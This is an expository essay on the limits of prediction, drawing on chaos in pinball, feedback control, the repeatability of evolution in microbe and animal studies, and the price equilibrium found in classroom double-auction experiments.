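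The exponent measures how slowly the uncertain share shrinks, not its initial size. Sommerer compares a basin boundary to the continental divide, which separates water that flows to the Atlantic from water that flows to the Pacific. High in the mountains of Montana it can be hard to tell which way water will go, but in most places it is clear. The outcome is also clear for most starts near either of his two chaotic attractors, unless the basins are riddled. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far the system is from a boundary as well as whether the boundary is fractal.

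McDonald and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common. Riddled basins are rarer because they typically require a symmetry in the system. Experimenters have nevertheless produced them in electronic circuits.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly an error grows in a simple mechanical game. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the game, a ball bounces among three disks on a flat, frictionless board. The disks have radius R = 2 cm and stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them.

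Suppose that we misjudge the ball's sideways position by a small distance db. It then hits the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. The angle of the surface there differs by at least db/R, and reflection doubles this difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

(2L/R) × db = 5 db.

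An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. The error is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so we can't predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. If we measured the ball's starting position with a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, our prediction would fail after four bounces. Making the measurement a million times more accurate would extend the prediction by only eight bounces.

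Heninger's board is flat, but a real pinball table slopes down towards a drain. The bumpers may knock the ball back up, but the slope brings it down again each time. So if nobody touches the flippers, we can still predict that the ball will be lost.

Heninger concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent pinball player would face a ceiling on skill, but his calculation shows only how far ahead anyone can predict a ball that nobody touches after the launch. As he acknowledges, professionals score well by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. What chaos implies for a superhuman AI depends partly on how often the AI could intervene in this way.

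### Steering instead of forecasting

The friend driving to the airport also relies on repeated correction. At each junction he compares where he is with where he wants to be and chooses the next turn accordingly, so he doesn't need to foresee every red light and closed road. If he takes a wrong turn, he loses a few minutes and plans a new route. The shortest remaining driving time works roughly like a Lyapunov function. It may rise after a mistake or a road closure, but a competent driver brings it down again until it reaches zero.

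A thermostat relies on *feedback*, in which a system measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to adjust what it does next. Von Bertalanffy's example is a person reaching for a pencil, whose nervous system detects how far the hand has missed and corrects the movement. He distinguishes feedback from the equifinality of an embryo or a chemical system, where the end state results from processes acting on one another without a special arrangement for detecting errors. Predicting the outcome also requires different information in the two cases. We can predict the amount of sugar in the tank from the rates of flow, but for a room with a thermostat we need the temperature setting and some assurance that the heating is powerful enough to reach it.

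We can see how much feedback helps by adding a hypothetical controller to Heninger's game. Errors grow fivefold between bounces. Suppose that the controller nudges the ball once per bounce and removes 90% of the error, but that imperfect measurement and nudging add a new error of up to 0.1 mm each time. If eₙ is the largest possible error after the nth correction, then

eₙ₊₁ = 5 × 0.1 × eₙ + 0.1 mm.

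This approaches 0.2 mm and stays there, so the ball can follow its planned path for thousands of bounces. The controller never needs to predict more than one bounce ahead, and its measurements are about a million times coarser than the width of an atom.

Feedback must correct errors faster than they grow. If the same controller could act only on every second bounce, the error would grow 25-fold between corrections. Removing 90% of it would leave it 2.5 times as large as it was after the previous correction, and the ball would soon be out of control. In general, if errors grow by a factor g between corrections and each correction removes a fraction c, the error shrinks only if g(1 − c) < 1. Delayed information causes a similar problem. People who turn up a shower and feel no change often turn it up again, then scald themselves when the hot water arrives.

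Corrections must also be strong enough. Suppose an error of size x grows at a rate λx, and the controller can push back at a rate of at most U. Once x exceeds U/λ, the error keeps growing even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can recover from a small tilt by moving the hand under it, but beyond a certain angle nobody can move their hand fast enough. A driver on the way to the airport can make up for a wrong turn, but not for a two-hour traffic jam if the flight leaves in an hour.

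A weak correction can be enough if it comes early, while the system is still near a basin boundary. A ball near the top of the ridge between two wells needs only a light push to roll into either one. Once it has rolled to the bottom, moving it to the other well takes enough energy to lift it over the ridge. In a contest, one side can therefore win by pushing its opponent past the point where correction is possible. For example, a chess player who has lost a queen may understand the mistake but no longer have the pieces to recover from it.

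## Natural selection and convergent evolution

Natural selection involves no planning, unlike the friend's drive to the airport. Mutations arise at random, and those that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common. Even so, separate lineages often end up with similar traits, as birds and bats did with wings. Biologists call this *convergent evolution*, and they have long argued about how much of the history of life it makes predictable.

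### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his prediction that a replay would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". His reason was *contingency*, meaning that the outcome depends on particular earlier events that could have gone differently. *Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) summarises his view as one in which evolutionary trajectories that start very close together diverge exponentially, much as trajectories do in a chaotic system.

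The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that few biological designs work, so lineages keep arriving at the same ones. By his count, flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. Madagascar's poisonous frogs closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics, although the two groups evolved separately. One single-celled parasite that lives in the guts of worms has evolved the shape of a tapeworm, with structures for attaching itself to its host. Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean, as described by Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*.

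Some of this disagreement comes from the two men considering different kinds of outcome. Conway Morris predicts "something very like" a bird or a dinosaur, a description that many different species would fit. Gould was more interested in which lineages survive. A replay of evolution could easily produce feathered fliers but no bird that we would recognise, and then both would be right. But they also disagree about some broad outcomes. Conway Morris thinks that something very like a human was inevitable, while Gould thought a replay would almost certainly produce nothing with human-like intelligence.

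### Predictable gains from unpredictable mutations

Biologists can use microbes to test how repeatable evolution is. In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) founded ten populations from each of 64 closely related strains of baker's yeast and let all 640 evolve under the same conditions for 500 generations. They measured each population's *fitness*, which for a microbe means roughly how fast it multiplies compared with a reference strain.

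The strains that began with lower fitness gained more, so one could predict a population's gain from its starting fitness. The mutations behind the gains were much harder to predict. The researchers sequenced 104 evolved clones and found that the founding strain had not constrained which mutations came later.

Other experiments support the result. Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, followed more than 18,000 yeast populations and found that fitness predicted their adaptation almost perfectly. Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018), in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness*, found the same pattern in fission yeast, a distantly related species, although some of their strains had large chromosome rearrangements. They conclude that repeatability depends on the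 level of description. Populations that adapt to the same conditions often have different changes in their DNA but very similar gains in fitness.

### Why fitter organisms gain less

*Epistasis* means that the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations the organism carries. An early chance mutation could therefore change the value of every later one, making fitness unpredictable. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues found that beneficial mutations help less in organisms that are already fitter, even when the mutations affect quite different processes in the cell. They call this simpler pattern *global epistasis*.

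Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, show how this pattern can arise from a large number of unrelated interactions between genes. In their simplest version, N₊ interactions each add one unit to fitness and N₋ interactions each subtract one. If ȳ is the average fitness of all possible combinations of genes, an organism's fitness is

y = ȳ + N₊ − N₋.

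Suppose that a mutation reverses a fraction v of the interactions, regardless of whether they were helping or harming. On average it turns vN₊ helpful interactions into harmful ones and vN₋ harmful interactions into helpful ones. Each reversal changes fitness by two units, so the average effect of the mutation is

s = −2vN₊ + 2vN₋ = −2v(y − ȳ).

Mutations are more harmful on average in fitter organisms, because fitter organisms have more helpful interactions to disrupt. Suppose an organism has 100 interactions and a mutation reverses ten of them at random. If 60 of the interactions are helpful, the mutation lowers fitness by four units on average and has about a 15% chance of raising it. If 80 are helpful, the average loss is 12 units and the chance of an improvement is about 0.4%.

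Reddy and Desai write the effect of a mutation as a sum of three terms: its average effect, a term that depends on the particular genes it occurs with, and a term that falls as fitness rises. If the last term dominates, a forecaster needs to know only the population's current fitness, not how it got there. This is the commuting condition that Butterfield calls meshing, with fitness as the macrostate. Two equally fit populations should then make similar fitness gains, even if they have no mutations in common.

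The argument requires many independent interactions. If a few genes dominate, a mutation can help more in fitter organisms instead of less. The model also predicts more scatter around the trend for mutations whose effects fall more steeply with fitness. Reddy and Desai tested this on published data for 91 yeast mutations, and their formula accounted for about 42% of the differences in scatter.

Gains can also become smaller without fitness approaching a maximum. Passagem-Santos and colleagues compared five models and found that one with no maximum correctly predicted how several species adapted. They suggest that laboratory populations may still be far from the best attainable fitness even when their progress has slowed. The yeast forecast can therefore predict how much fitness a population will gain over a given period without relying on a fixed end state, like the bottom of a bowl, where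 evolution would stop.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 initially identical populations of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. Every day, researchers transfer a sample of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The experiment has run for more than 80,000 generations. Reddy and Desai show fitness curves for 11 of the populations over the first 50,000 generations. The curves are very similar, although the populations acquired different mutations.

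The liquid also contains about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and none of the other 11 has evolved it since.

The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying error placed a second copy of the gene beside a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. This gave the cells a weak ability to use citrate. The protein expels another useful molecule for every citrate it brings in, and a later mutation let the cells recover those molecules. Their descendants then took over the population.

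Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested whether citrate use had come from a lucky mutation that could have happened at any time. They restarted evolution from samples frozen at different points in the population's history. Citrate users rarely appeared, even after months. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that none came from bacteria frozen before generation 20,000. Bacteria from the branch that had originally evolved citrate use produced them most often. If the chance of evolving citrate use had stayed the same, early bacteria should have produced citrate users as often as later ones, so earlier mutations had apparently raised it.

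To find out what had changed, Leon and colleagues inserted an active copy of the citrate gene into strains from different stages. It gave the original ancestor a barely detectable advantage of about 1%, and the strain in which citrate use evolved an advantage of just over 2%. But it harmed 11 of 23 other strains, reducing the fitness of five by more than 20%. The researchers conclude that the lineage had to avoid mutations that made citrate use harmful. Adaptation also had to slow down, because in the early years bacteria with more beneficial mutations would have outcompeted weak citrate users before they could improve.

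In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that citrate use needed any such history. When their group gave *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate users evolved within 12 to 100 generations. When the group used a mixture of glucose and citrate, as Lenski does, but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared within two weeks. The group used the K12 strain, whereas Lenski uses the B strain, which has a broken gene and needs a further mutation before it can recover the expelled molecules. Minnich and Hovde think the bacteria in all 12 flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had chosen K12.

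They also estimate that the two mutations strain B needs would occur together in about one cell in 10¹⁴. By their figures, about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by the time citrate use was fully developed, so we should expect roughly one success from rarity alone. Lenski and others reply that experiments under different conditions are irrelevant to what happened in his flasks. The new experiments show that citrate use evolves readily under stronger selection or from a different strain, but they don't explain why late bacteria did better than early ones in Blount's replays, which all used strain B.

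Conway Morris accepts that the contingency was real but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can acquire the ability from plasmids, small rings of DNA that pass between bacteria. These facts are a good reason to predict that some bacteria will eat citrate wherever it is plentiful, but they would not have helped anyone in 1988 predict which of Lenski's flasks would evolve citrate use, or when.

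Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, point out that people use "contingency" both for an unlikely event and for an event that depends on an earlier one. Dependence on an earlier event need not make evolution unpredictable, because if one mutation is almost certain to occur, a second one that depends on it can be predictable too. The researchers grew five populations of *E. coli* and then gave them no new food for six years. Excluding bacteria with unusually high mutation rates, almost 90% of the mutations fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, and these places make up less than 6% of the genome. About a third of these places also showed signs of contingency, because mutations there tended to occur together with mutations elsewhere.

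### Lizards and fish

Islands come closer than most natural settings to an experiment with replicates. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, *Anolis* lizards evolved largely independently into similar sets of specialists. Those that live on thin twigs have short legs and slender bodies, while those that perch low on tree trunks and hunt on the ground have long legs and run fast. Biologists recognise six types. Cuba and Hispaniola have all six, but Puerto Rico lacks one and Jamaica lacks two. Cuba also has large, slow anoles that eat snails and have no close counterpart on the other islands. Someone who knew the anoles on three of the islands could have predicted most of the types on the fourth, but not every species.

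Tobler and colleagues asked why some lineages converge more than others. They studied ten lineages of small fish that had independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that poisons most animals. They measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the fishes' gills and compared all 45 pairs of lineages. The number of genes whose activity had shifted in the same way in both lineages ranged from 0 to 412.

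The pairs with the most similar springs, in climate and water chemistry, shared the most shifts in gene activity. Close relatives did not share detectably more than distant ones. The selection pressure was therefore more specific than life in a sulfide spring, and some apparent accidents of history may have been responses to differences between the springs that nobody had considered. However, the evidence is a correlation, and part of it may come from fish adjusting to the water during their own lifetimes. The researchers also warn that relatedness might matter more in other cases, because all animals have inherited similar ways of dealing with small amounts of sulfide.

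Three of the species live in the same spring and show very similar gene activity, but earlier work found little convergence in their DNA. As with the yeast, convergence was stronger at the higher level, which here is gene activity.

### How many solutions there are

Convergence in DNA or gene activity should be more common when there are fewer ways to produce a trait. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, explored this by simulating the evolution of a new body part. Fifty regulatory genes controlled its traits, and only the activity levels of these genes could change at first. A list of 50 activity levels, X, produces a list of traits, z, according to the equation

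CX = z,

where the matrix C records how strongly each gene affects each trait.

The more traits selection acts on, the fewer combinations of gene activity satisfy it. Suppose there are only two genes, and selection favours activity levels that add up to 10. Levels of 5 and 5 work, as do 9 and 1 or any other pair with that sum. If selection also requires the first level to exceed the second by 2, the only solution is 6 and 4. In general, each independent requirement removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With 50 genes and 10 traits, 40 dimensions remain, but with 50 traits there is at most one solution.

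The researchers simulated 20 lineages for each number of traits under selection. When the lineages started with different gene activity, those selected on few traits stayed different, because each could reach a solution near its own starting point. Those selected on many traits became more alike. When all the lineages started with the same gene activity, they differed most at an intermediate number of traits, because with few traits they hardly had to change and with many they had to change in the same way.

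Jiang and colleagues suggest that this could explain *deep homology*, in which distantly related animals use the same regulatory genes to build organs that evolved separately, such as the eyes of insects and vertebrates. The usual explanation is that the animals inherited a simple precursor of the organ from a common ancestor. The simulations show that selection could produce the similarity without such a precursor, but not that it did so in any real case. The result also depends on the genes having fixed effects, since the lineages converged less when the researchers let C evolve. When selection acted on many traits at once, lineages adapted more slowly and ended up less fit, so they may not reach the solution even when there is only one.

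Lobkovsky and Koonin review experiments on antibiotic resistance that show a similar contrast. *E. coli* can become resistant to trimethoprim through mutations in one gene and the DNA that controls it. These mutations appeared in nearly the same order in separate populations, and resistance rose in steps. Resistance to chloramphenicol and doxycycline can come from about a dozen genes. Having more routes to resistance made the path harder to predict, because the populations shared fewer mutations, but it also made their fitness increase more smoothly.

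### Numbers, time and a supply of mutations

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears by chance while it is still rare. Under standard assumptions, a mutation that gives its carriers an advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of spreading, so one with a 2% advantage has about a 96% chance of being lost. If such a mutation arises in one cell in a billion per generation, the average wait for a copy that spreads is about 2,500 generations in a population of ten million cells and about 2.5 million generations in a population of 10,000. This calculation leaves out competition from other mutations, which can make the wait much longer, as it did for citrate.

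The wait for any particular mutation also varies widely. Total fitness gains are easier to predict when they come from many mutations, since a delay in one matters less. Citrate use needed two specific changes, too few for the delays to average out.

Small populations can also evolve predictably if they already contain the necessary genetic variants. In *Beyond Fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied populations of about a thousand fruit flies. Some had reproduced on a 10-day cycle for hundreds of generations, and others on a 28-day cycle, which favours slower development and longer life. The researchers switched ten populations from each cycle to the other. The flies soon developed and died at the ages typical of their new cycle. By the end, none of about 1.4 million variable sites in their DNA differed significantly from the same sites in flies that had long lived on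 that cycle.

Populations of a thousand are too small for new mutations to explain such a fast response. Many genetic variants that seemed to have disappeared during the earlier selection were still present in a few flies. In one population, the researchers searched more deeply at about 214,000 sites where a standard search had found only one variant, and confirmed a second at about 24,000 of them. They propose that the rare variants survived because they harm flies at one stage of life and help them at another. All the populations descended from the same original stock, so the result doesn't show that unrelated species would respond as similarly.

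### Traits that evolved only once

Critics object that lists of convergences can make evolution look more predictable than it is, because biologists notice repeated traits and seldom count the ones that evolved only once. The elephant's trunk is useful, but no other living animal has anything quite like it. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is easier to document than contingency. A trait that evolved only once may be an accident, or its lineage may have faced a problem that others did not.

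Some claimed cases of convergence are also weaker than they first appeared. Jiang and colleagues describe studies that found matching genetic changes in echolocating mammals, such as bats and dolphins. Later studies accounted for chance matches and found little sign of convergence across the animals' whole genomes. A trait with only a few possible states will often evolve twice without selection.

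Conway Morris answers the objection by arguing that apparently unique events may not have been unique. Mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells, seem to descend from a bacterium that began living inside another cell only once. He suggests that this could have happened several times, and that later evolution made the descendants so alike that we can no longer tell. An amoeba called *Paulinella* offers some support, since it acquired a photosynthetic bacterium separately from the event that gave rise to chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants. But if every apparently unique event might be a convergence whose traces have vanished, it is hard to see what evidence would count against him.

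A better test is to define the trait first, list all the lineages that could have evolved it, and count the failures as well as the successes. Lenski's experiment allows such a count for citrate use, which evolved in one of 12 populations. If each population had the same chance of evolving it over the period, that result is compatible with a chance from about 0.2% to 38%, so a forecaster would still be very unsure about a thirteenth. The yeast experiments provide stronger evidence because they include hundreds of populations and the researchers measured the gains of all of them.

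Human-like intelligence has evolved only once that we know of, and we have no good list of the cases in which it could have evolved but didn't. We can infer little about the odds from the fact that it evolved here, because nobody could have asked the question on a planet where it hadn't. Conway Morris points to sophisticated thinking in crows as a sign that there is more than one path to it. Crows are good evidence that some kinds of problem-solving evolve repeatedly, but we can't infer from them how often a lineage that reaches their level goes on to develop language and technology.

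## Competitive markets

Prices often settle at a predictable level even though no buyer or seller is aiming for it. Economists predict this level from what buyers would pay and what it costs sellers to supply the good, without needing to know who haggles with whom or in what order.

Suppose five people each want one crate of apples and five others each have one to sell. The buyers would pay at most $10, $8, $7, $4 and $2. The sellers' costs are $1, $3, $6, $9 and $11. If nobody trades at a loss, we can count the willing buyers and sellers at any price.

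| Price | Willing buyers | Willing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 4 | 2 |
| $5 | 3 | 2 |
| $6.50 | 3 | 3 |
| $8 | 2 | 3 |
| $9.50 | 1 | 4 |

At $5, three buyers compete for two crates, so a buyer who would otherwise go without has a reason to offer more. At $8, three sellers compete for two buyers, so a seller has a reason to accept less. The numbers of buyers and sellers match only at prices from $6 to $7, where three crates change hands. Economists call any such price an *equilibrium price*.

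We found this price without describing how the traders think, but we assumed that the price keeps moving until shortages and surpluses disappear. Textbooks often justify this assumption with a story from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, in which an auctioneer calls out one price after another and nobody trades until supply equals demand. *Price Formation in Double Auctions* cites the economist Frank Hahn's objection that this story doesn't explain how prices coordinate people.

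### Smith's classroom auctions

The economist Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested whether real traders would find the equilibrium without an auctioneer. He divided a class of students into buyers and sellers and gave each a card with a private number. A buyer's number was the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's was the least he could accept. Anyone could call out a bid or an offer at any time, and anyone on the other side could accept it. This is called a *double auction* because both sides name prices. After five to ten minutes, Smith closed the market, then reopened it with the same cards.

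His first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25 on each side. Supply and demand predicted six trades at $2.00. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Trading period | Trades | Average price | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
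| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

The students came within three cents of the prediction in under an hour, although none of them knew anyone else's limit. The cards also allowed other results. Smith points out that the $3.25 buyer could have bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on down the list, making 11 trades at 11 different prices.

Prices moved strongly toward the prediction in eight of his ten tests. In one of them, no seller needed more than $4 but the predicted price was $10.75, because buyers were competing for too few units. The average price began at $5.29 and rose to $7.17, $9.06 and then $10.90.

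### Traders who choose at random

Economists usually assume that people choose whatever serves them best. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that this assumption isn't needed to explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose a shopper has $100 and spends a random part of it on bread. At $1 a loaf she buys between 0 and 100 loaves, or 50 on average. At $2 a loaf she buys between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. One shopper's purchases are unpredictable, but across 10,000 independent shoppers the individual differences mostly cancel, as they do among molecules in a box, and the average at $1 a loaf will be 50, give or take 0.3.

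Becker's argument covers how much people buy at a given price, but not how a market arrives at that price. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recounts how he and Dan Gode came to study this. Many people had blamed computer trading for the 1987 stock market crash, and Sunder responded by teaching a course in which students wrote trading programs. The students asked their teachers to enter a program too. Gode and Sunder's was one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between his cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and her value. The program had no memory and was not designed to make a profit. Prices still came close to equilibrium, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain it.

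In experiments published in 1993, Gode and Sunder compared these traders with graduate business students and with other random traders that could bid or ask anything from 1 to 200, even at a loss. Each market had 12 traders, and the researchers used five patterns of supply and demand. They measured *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible total. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that efficiency was close to 99% for both the students and the random traders that could not trade at a loss, and about 90% at best for the unconstrained traders.

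The apple market shows why the ban on losses matters so much. The largest possible gain comes from selling the three cheapest crates to the three buyers who value them most, and is (10 + 8 + 7) − (1 + 3 + 6) = $15. The price doesn't affect this total, because whatever a buyer pays, a seller receives. If all ten people trade, even at a loss, the total gain is only $1, an efficiency of 7%. With the ban, the $9 seller can trade only with the $10 buyer, and the $11 seller can't trade with anyone.

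Some waste is still possible. If the $4 buyer gets a crate from the $1 seller, the $7 buyer may go without, and the total gain falls to $12. Sunder describes a simple model that limits this kind of loss. In one case, a single seller has a cost of $0, one buyer values the good at $1, and a very large number of other buyers each value it at β dollars, where β is less than 1. In each round, everyone names a random price that would not cause them a loss. The highest bidder then trades with the seller asking the lowest price if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

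The crowd is so large that its best bid is almost exactly β. It wins a round if the $1 buyer bids below β and the seller also asks for less than β, which has a probability of β². The $1 buyer wins if her bid is above both β and the seller's price, which has a probability of (1 − β²)/2. If neither happens, they try again. The crowd therefore ends up with the good with probability

2β²/(1 + β²).

If the crowd values the good at β dollars and gets it, the market loses 1 − β of the possible gain. A lower value makes this loss larger but also makes the crowd less likely to outbid anyone. At 10 cents, the crowd gets the good only 2% of the time. At 90 cents, it gets the good about 90% of the time, but the loss is only 10 cents. The expected loss is highest, at 21%, when the crowd values the good at about 60 cents.

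### How much the traders need to know

Critics question whether Gode and Sunder's traders lack intelligence. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* argues that they are more rational than economists had believed, because no trade they make leaves them worse off. Sunder replies that a ban on losses is hardly different from the rule that traders must be able to pay for what they buy. I find this only partly convincing, because a market can check whether a buyer has the money but has to rely on her to know whether she values the apples at more than she is paying.

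A market needs more capable traders to reach its equilibrium price than to be efficient. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images. For example, if every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more sellers than buyers, the equilibrium price is $50. Random traders never sell below $50 and often sell above it, so their average price is too high. Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple form of machine learning and got prices much closer to those of human traders. Othman (2008) calls their analysis of the probabilities flawed but considers the learning traders an important contribution.

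Smith had tried almost exactly this market with students. His sellers all had a minimum price of $3.10, which was also the predicted price, but prices settled about 20 cents higher because the sellers refused to go lower. He later repeated the experiment with real money, including five cents for making a trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. Unlike random traders, the students could respond to an incentive and learn from earlier rounds.

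### Rules, numbers and market power

Smith's traders did worst when he changed the rules so that only sellers could name prices. In the first period, several buyers accepted high offers, then watched later buyers pay much less. They refused high offers from then on, and the average price fell to $2.12, below the predicted $2.25. When Smith let buyers bid again, prices moved back toward equilibrium.

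A price ceiling set above the equilibrium price doesn't stop anyone from trading at equilibrium, but experiments with people found that such ceilings still changed prices. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder reproduced five of the seven known effects with random traders. The ceilings had no effect on prices in markets that had already settled.

Smith needed only a few dozen traders, provided they did not collude and everyone could hear every bid and offer. Smith, Williams and colleagues later ran 48 experiments to test whether sealed-bid auctions were as robust as the double auction (*Competitive Market Institutions*, 1982).

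Whether any one trader can move the price alone matters more than the number of traders. Suppose one person in the apple market owns the three crates with the lowest costs. If she sells all three at $7, the highest equilibrium price, her profit is $11. If she holds back the third crate and sells the other two at $8, her profit is $12, and her rivals' costs are too high for them to undercut her. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that such market power consistently pulled prices away from equilibrium in the laboratory, while telling the traders everyone's values and costs did not.

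The values also have to stay fixed long enough for the price to settle. In one test, Smith gave new cards to a graduate economics class that had earlier traded within 1% of equilibrium. The new cards raised the predicted price to $3.45, but the average price overshot to $3.68, and two sellers whose costs should have kept them out of the market found buyers. The average fell to $3.52 in the next period. Smith acknowledges that supply and demand in real markets change constantly, so a real price may be moving toward an equilibrium that is itself changing.

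### When prices have nowhere to settle

In the apple market example, everything outside the market is fixed, including how much money people have. In a whole economy, prices also affect incomes. If the price of wheat rises, farmers become richer and may eat more wheat themselves. Becker's argument does not rule this out, because his shoppers had a fixed $100.

Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that an economy's *excess demand*, the amount by which demand for each good exceeds supply at given prices, can have almost any shape even if every consumer chooses rationally. It must have no jumps, depend only on relative prices, and have a total value of zero across all goods. Under standard assumptions, these restrictions guarantee at least one equilibrium, but there may be several, and prices may move away from an equilibrium instead of toward it.

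Herbert Scarf had already published an example in 1960 in which prices never settle. Three people each own one kilo of a different good. The owner of the apples wants equal amounts of apples and bread, the owner of the bread wants equal amounts of bread and cheese, and the owner of the cheese wants equal amounts of cheese and apples. Let a, b and c be the prices of apples, bread and cheese. Walras's auctioneer raises each price at a rate equal to its excess demand, so for apples

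da/dt = a/(a + b) + c/(c + a) − 1.

The first term is the quantity of apples that their owner keeps, the second is the quantity that the owner of the cheese buys, and the 1 is the supply. The equations for bread and cheese have the same form. The three prices are equal in equilibrium, and each person exchanges half a kilo. But the equations imply that neither a² + b² + c² nor the product abc ever changes. For any given value of a² + b² + c², the product is largest when the prices are equal. Prices that start out unequal have a smaller product, so they can never become equal and instead circle the equilibrium forever.

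The theorem and the example show what can happen, but not how often it does. Real markets also have no auctioneer who forbids trade until all the prices are right. Ladley reports that Gode, Sunder and a colleague found that random traders ended up close to equilibrium in a small two-good economy. But in another study, efficiency fell when traders traded in several linked markets. A forecast for one good in a stable economy is therefore much better supported than a forecast for every price at once.

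### Goods that people buy to resell

Smith's students in 1962 could not resell what they bought, so each buyer could judge a price against the number on her card. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade an asset that paid a dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. Everyone knew the odds of each possible dividend. If the average dividend was 24 cents and 15 payments were left, the asset was worth $3.60 on average, and that average fell by 24 cents each period.

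Prices should have followed this value down, but in 14 of the 22 experiments they rose well above it and then crashed. Bubbles were less common, but still occurred, among traders who had taken part before. Prices could depart from the asset's value even though traders knew it, because a trader can sensibly pay $4 for something worth $3 if she expects to sell it for $5. The most each trader will pay then depends on what she expects the others to do.

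Expectations can also upset markets where nobody speculates. Suppose farmers decide how much to plant from the price they expect at harvest. If they expect e dollars a tonne, they grow e tonnes, and the crop sells at

p = 120 − 2e.

The equilibrium price is $40. If an economist forecasts $41 and every farmer believes it, they plant slightly too much and the price is $38. If they then expect each year's price to match the previous year's, the next prices are $44, $32, $56 and $8. Only a forecast of $40 comes true when every farmer believes it. A market forecaster therefore has to allow for the effect of the forecast itself, which isn't necessary when forecasting the behaviour of a gas.

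In a stock market, a forecast that would have been correct can become wrong because people act on it. If everyone becomes convinced that a share's price will double next month, they will buy it today, and the price will rise now instead.

### Patterns and particulars

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished predicting a pattern from predicting particular events. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, he imagined a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, we would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, which we can't. But if we know the rules, we can still say what kinds of action to expect. Hayek thought economics was mostly limited to predicting patterns, and he insisted that such predictions were still scientific because they could turn out to be false.

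The price in Smith's first test was specific enough to be worth predicting. The limits on the cards allowed trades from $0.75 to $3.25, and the final average was within three cents of the forecast. On a real exchange, nobody can see the traders' limits, so forecasters usually have to predict something less specific. *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) uses data from the London Stock Exchange to test a model in which traders place orders at random. The model relates the rate at which orders arrive to the market's statistical properties, but it doesn't predict which shares will go up.

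We also can't predict who will prosper from an equilibrium price. Efficiency measures the traders' total gain, not how they divide it, and Sunder notes that knowing the equilibrium is little help in finding a profitable trading strategy. We can predict which sellers in the apple market will find buyers only because we started with a list of their costs, and nobody has such a list for the firms that will be competing in ten years.

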